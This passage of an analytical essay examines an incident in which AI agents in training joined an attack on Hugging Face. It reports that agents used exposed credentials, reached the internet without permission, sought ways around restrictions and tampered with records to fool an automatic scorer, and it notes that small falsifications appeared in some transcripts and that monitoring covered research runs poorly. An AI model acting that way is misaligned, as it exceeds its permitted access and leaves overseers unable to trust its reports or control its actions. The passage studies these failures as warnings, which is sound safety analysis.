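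One comparison in OpenAI's technical report shows how useful the full count can be. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and its creators had suggested that some were impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Like the commission's count of cold flights, this comparison points to a condition that staff can look for in advance. A developer could remove impossible tasks from its tests, or at least watch more closely when an agent gets stuck.

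### Whether the small failures gave usable warning

The Hugging Face breach is surprisingly good evidence for assumption 3, that small failures carry information about large ones. In May, agents in training had already looked for missing files on Hugging Face's website, used other people's exposed credentials there and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack, but it resembled much of what happened in July.

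Most of this information was in records that OpenAI searched only afterwards. Some of it had reached staff, but in separate pieces. By late June, the people working with the long-running model had paused access because they had learned that a persistent model will look for ways around its restrictions. The cyber evaluations continued with another model that OpenAI had trained for persistence. OpenAI had put its safeguards where it had last seen problems. Its monitoring had concentrated on staff who used models for coding, and it covered research runs less well.

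The sycophancy case was a weaker warning because no one could tell from the testers' unease what to fix. Small failures seem most useful when someone can name the standard they violate and the report reaches a person who can stop other teams' work as well as their own.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the breach was a major warning shot "and might be the last one we get". Her pessimism is speculative, but her team's findings offer a reason for it. The investigators could work out why agents joined the attack largely because the agents had written out their reasoning. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but they did tamper with records to fool the automatic scorer, and at least 7 percent of the transcripts the team examined contained small falsifications. NASA's engineers, by contrast, could at least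 trust what they saw when they took a joint apart, because a damaged O-ring could not alter the inspection report.
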